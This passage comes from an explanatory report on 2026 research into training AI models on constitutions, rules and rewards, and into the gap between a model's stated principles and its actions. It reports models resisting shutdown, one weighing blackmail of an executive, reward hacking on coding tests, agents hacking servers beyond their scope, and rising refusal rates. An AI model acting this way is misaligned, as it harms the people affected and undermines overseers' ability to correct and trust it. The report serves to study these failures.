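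Midtraining's advantage also shrank as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. Li and colleagues kept the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With midtraining, the models needed a tenth to a sixtieth as many examples to reach the same result. But on Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually matched midtraining. Both methods brought harmful actions close to zero, so the test became too easy to show a difference between them. A developer who can generate examples cheaply with a model may therefore gain less from midtraining than one who has to pay experts to write them.

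#### Bare rules, more rules and explained values

The same method can test whether a model should follow rules or exercise judgment. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One gave only the rules, another divided each rule into many more specific ones, and the third explained the values behind each rule. The two longer specifications were the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three.

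Both longer versions led to fewer harmful actions than the bare rules. They differed more in how often the models reinterpreted a rule to justify harm. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes one such case, in which a model treated its own deletion as an irreversible action that a safety rule required it to prevent.

| Model | Bare rules | More specific rules | Explained values |
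|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

These rates of misuse are evidence in favour of explanations, but not for relying entirely on a model's general sense of right and wrong. The Decoder reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human. Adding specific rules also helped, which supports Barak's view that models may need more rules as they meet more complex situations.

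A later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), found that giving reasons made little difference. The researchers trained a small open model on three constitutions with the same rules. One gave no reasons for the rules, another told the model to follow them because they were in its constitution, and the third derived them from support for America. The resulting models behaved much alike, both before and after the researchers rewarded them for breaking the rules. But the third constitution used support for America to justify even the rule against helping people cause serious harm, whereas Li and colleagues' specification gave reasons that bore directly on what an AI should do when facing replacement. The two results are compatible if it matters how good the reasons are, though no experiment has tested this directly.

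### When documents are not enough

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result in March 2026, two months before the two Anthropic studies. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs in fictional scenarios choose the right action. They trained a second copy on documents in which the AIs choose the wrong action, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three on the same mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

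On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the model trained on good examples scored highest and the one trained on bad examples scored lowest, as expected. The differences were small and mostly disappeared in less similar tests. In realistic conversations, models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than the model trained without them. On a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad behaviour did better than the one trained on good behaviour. On agentic tasks, average scores didn't differ significantly.

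The researchers suggest that either kind of document may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which could have helped it learn good behaviour more easily. If so, the stories' topic mattered more than their lessons.

Unlike Anthropic's experiment, OpenAI's used documents that described fictional choices, not a constitution or the reasons behind one, and deliberately left out safety training. Li and colleagues got their large reductions only when midtraining came before examples of good behaviour, so OpenAI's result doesn't contradict theirs. On a blackmail test, which both companies used in some form, the model trained on good examples did behave better than the one trained on bad examples. OpenAI's result is stronger evidence against the idea that stories about good AIs will be enough on their own.

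According to the University of Oxford's *New research investigates whether introducing constitutional principles earlier can improve AI safety*, an Oxford-led team trained a model on documents based on Anthropic's constitution during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The team compared it with a control model after midtraining, after fine-tuning on good answers, and after further training on unrelated tasks. The model trained on the documents did better on several safety tests, including unfamiliar questions, and was less likely to blackmail. Some of its advantages faded under pressure or when values conflicted, which are common features of situations where a model might do harm. Including the constitution mattered more than how the researchers structured the material.

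Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The team taught the model a list of traits by midtraining it on documents and fine-tuning it on single exchanges in which an assistant gives difficult advice, then tested it in four less familiar situations. In one, the model played a therapist while another model, posing as a client, pressed it over many turns to agree with the client's delusions. In another, an automated auditor had five turns to get the model to violate a trait. Fine-tuning helped in all four tests. Midtraining helped in most of them and often added to the effect of fine-tuning.

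Midtraining took the team many weeks to get right, and early attempts severely damaged the model's other abilities. When the team used example conversations to teach the model to ask for clarification at suitable moments, it learned to ask all the time, even when someone asked what 1 + 1 is. Each example was sensible by itself, but too few showed cases where asking was unnecessary. People who write examples by hand could make the same mistake, but a model can repeat a pattern across thousands of examples before anyone notices.

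#### Rules that no example demonstrates

A principle can mention a harm that no training example covers. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with invented rules, so that the models could not have learned the answers in pretraining. The models had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage, following either a seven-clause charter or the aim of making as much money as possible.

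The researchers trained models on documents about the whole charter, then fine-tuned them on examples that demonstrated only five of its seven clauses. The models learned those five fully. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% for the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. These gains shrank when the researchers also replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two clauses with descriptions.

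This is a rare direct measurement of how well a written rule works without examples, and compliance of 53% would be far too low for a serious harm. Models may follow real principles more often, because pretraining text already contains a lot about why blackmail or fraud is wrong. The training was also much simpler than a leading developer's. Still, the result is a reason not to assume a model will follow a principle just because the constitution contains it.

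Baines and colleagues also tested how firmly models held what they had learned. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured profit, that figure fell to 13%. In the reverse experiment, a model midtrained to seek profit chose it 92% of the time, but only 46% after the same number of examples favouring the charter.

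Bayes' rule may explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose midtraining makes the charter 100 times as likely as profit to be the right explanation. Any number of examples that fit both explanations equally well won't change those odds. But if each conflicting example is ten times as likely under profit as under the charter, two of them make the explanations equally likely, and a third makes profit ten times as likely as the charter.

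Accurate labels and examples are important even for a model that has learned a good constitution, because a consistent error in a small share of the data could decide what the model learns if the rest of the data fits both the right lesson and the wrong one. The early crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers was an error of this kind, and an AI judge's bias could have the same effect. Correct labels can have just as much influence. If a developer has a few hundred clear cases of a new harm in which the right and wrong lessons lead to different behaviour, those cases may be more useful than many thousands of routine ones.

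#### Rewards that work against the constitution

Reinforcement learning can reward behaviour that the constitution forbids, such as cheating to pass a coding test. Khursheed and colleagues found that models trained on a constitution learned to break its rules when later rewards favoured this, although some of the earlier training survived in other situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to keep such cheating from leading to broader misbehaviour, using about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that presented the cheating as compatible with good character on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tests. Broader misbehaviour still developed once the model had learned to cheat. These results fit Kutasov and colleagues' warning that their methods can't replace good reinforcement learning.

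### Rewarding good behaviour in realistic situations

OpenAI had more success later in 2026 by changing the rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in subjects such as health, law and engineering, with written criteria for a good answer. The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained with the same amount of computation on the usual data alone.

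The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. Sixteen of the tests were based on data from real ChatGPT use, and the model improved on 14 of those, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise artificial tests.

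A stricter experiment limited the new conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests for deception and for cheating on impossible coding tasks. This is strong evidence that good behaviour can carry over to new topics and settings. The tests may still depend on some of the same traits as the training, because a model that learns to admit uncertainty about a diagnosis may also be less likely to lie about its code. The researchers regard this as part of their hypothesis, since a trait that many harms depend on would be worth training.

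The researchers also trained a model on the same varied conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions, not for the fifteen traits. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Training on varied situations was therefore not enough without a reward that reflected the right standard.

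This comparison changes the standard but keeps the conversations the same. To compare human and AI labels, a study would have to give people and an AI judge the same standard, conversations and answers to assess. Neither Jagadeesh and colleagues nor the other 2026 studies from OpenAI and Anthropic did this. Models wrote most of the new training material in these studies, so the studies support using models to produce safety data. But people might have produced equally good data from the same principles, at greater cost.

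Some of the improvement came with more refusals. Full or partial refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The model scored perfectly on a test of emotional reliance, up from 0.825, but its refusal rate there rose by 33 percentage points, and a lonely user might need a thoughtful answer more than a refusal. Refusals don't account for the whole gain, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

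### Calling an act harmful and doing it anyway

A model may identify an act as wrong and still do it. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model considers using an executive's affair to stop its own shutdown. It acknowledges that this could count as blackmail, then decides that its assigned goal of serving American interests matters more. After training on the advice data, a model in the same situation considers five options and rejects blackmail as coercive and a violation of privacy. It accepts the shutdown because the company's leaders legitimately approved it.

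This gap also appears outside fictional scenarios. Khursheed and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

An incident in July 2026 is harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing an AI agent's hacking abilities when the agent acted against real people and software outside the test. The agent had internet access and was running without the usual safety filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers, who were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

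If the agent thought its targets were fictional, it may not have been acting against its own judgment. The same model might call an attack on real people harmful if asked separately, and might label another model's transcript correctly when acting as a judge.

Models can also avoid the conflict by misreading the facts. In a review of other security incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A principle against attacking real people has little effect when a model wrongly concludes that the people aren't real. Khursheed and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on a constitution and then rewarded for breaking it. The models' written reasoning usually included an argument that their rules didn't cover the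 request, which suggests that the models had not simply forgotten the rules.

In the critique-and-revision stage of constitutional AI, the model revises its answers to particular prompts. This can improve its behavior in other situations only if the model generalizes from what it learned on those prompts. The same is true of more accurate labels for those prompts, whether they come from people or an AI judge.

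The gap also makes it risky to judge a model by its statements about its principles. Google DeepMind's early midtrained models could list the traits they were supposed to have before they reliably showed them in conversation. Some of Baines and colleagues' models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still chose the most profitable ship. When asked about the charter in ordinary chat, the researchers' two charter-trained models endorsed it about equally often, although one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.
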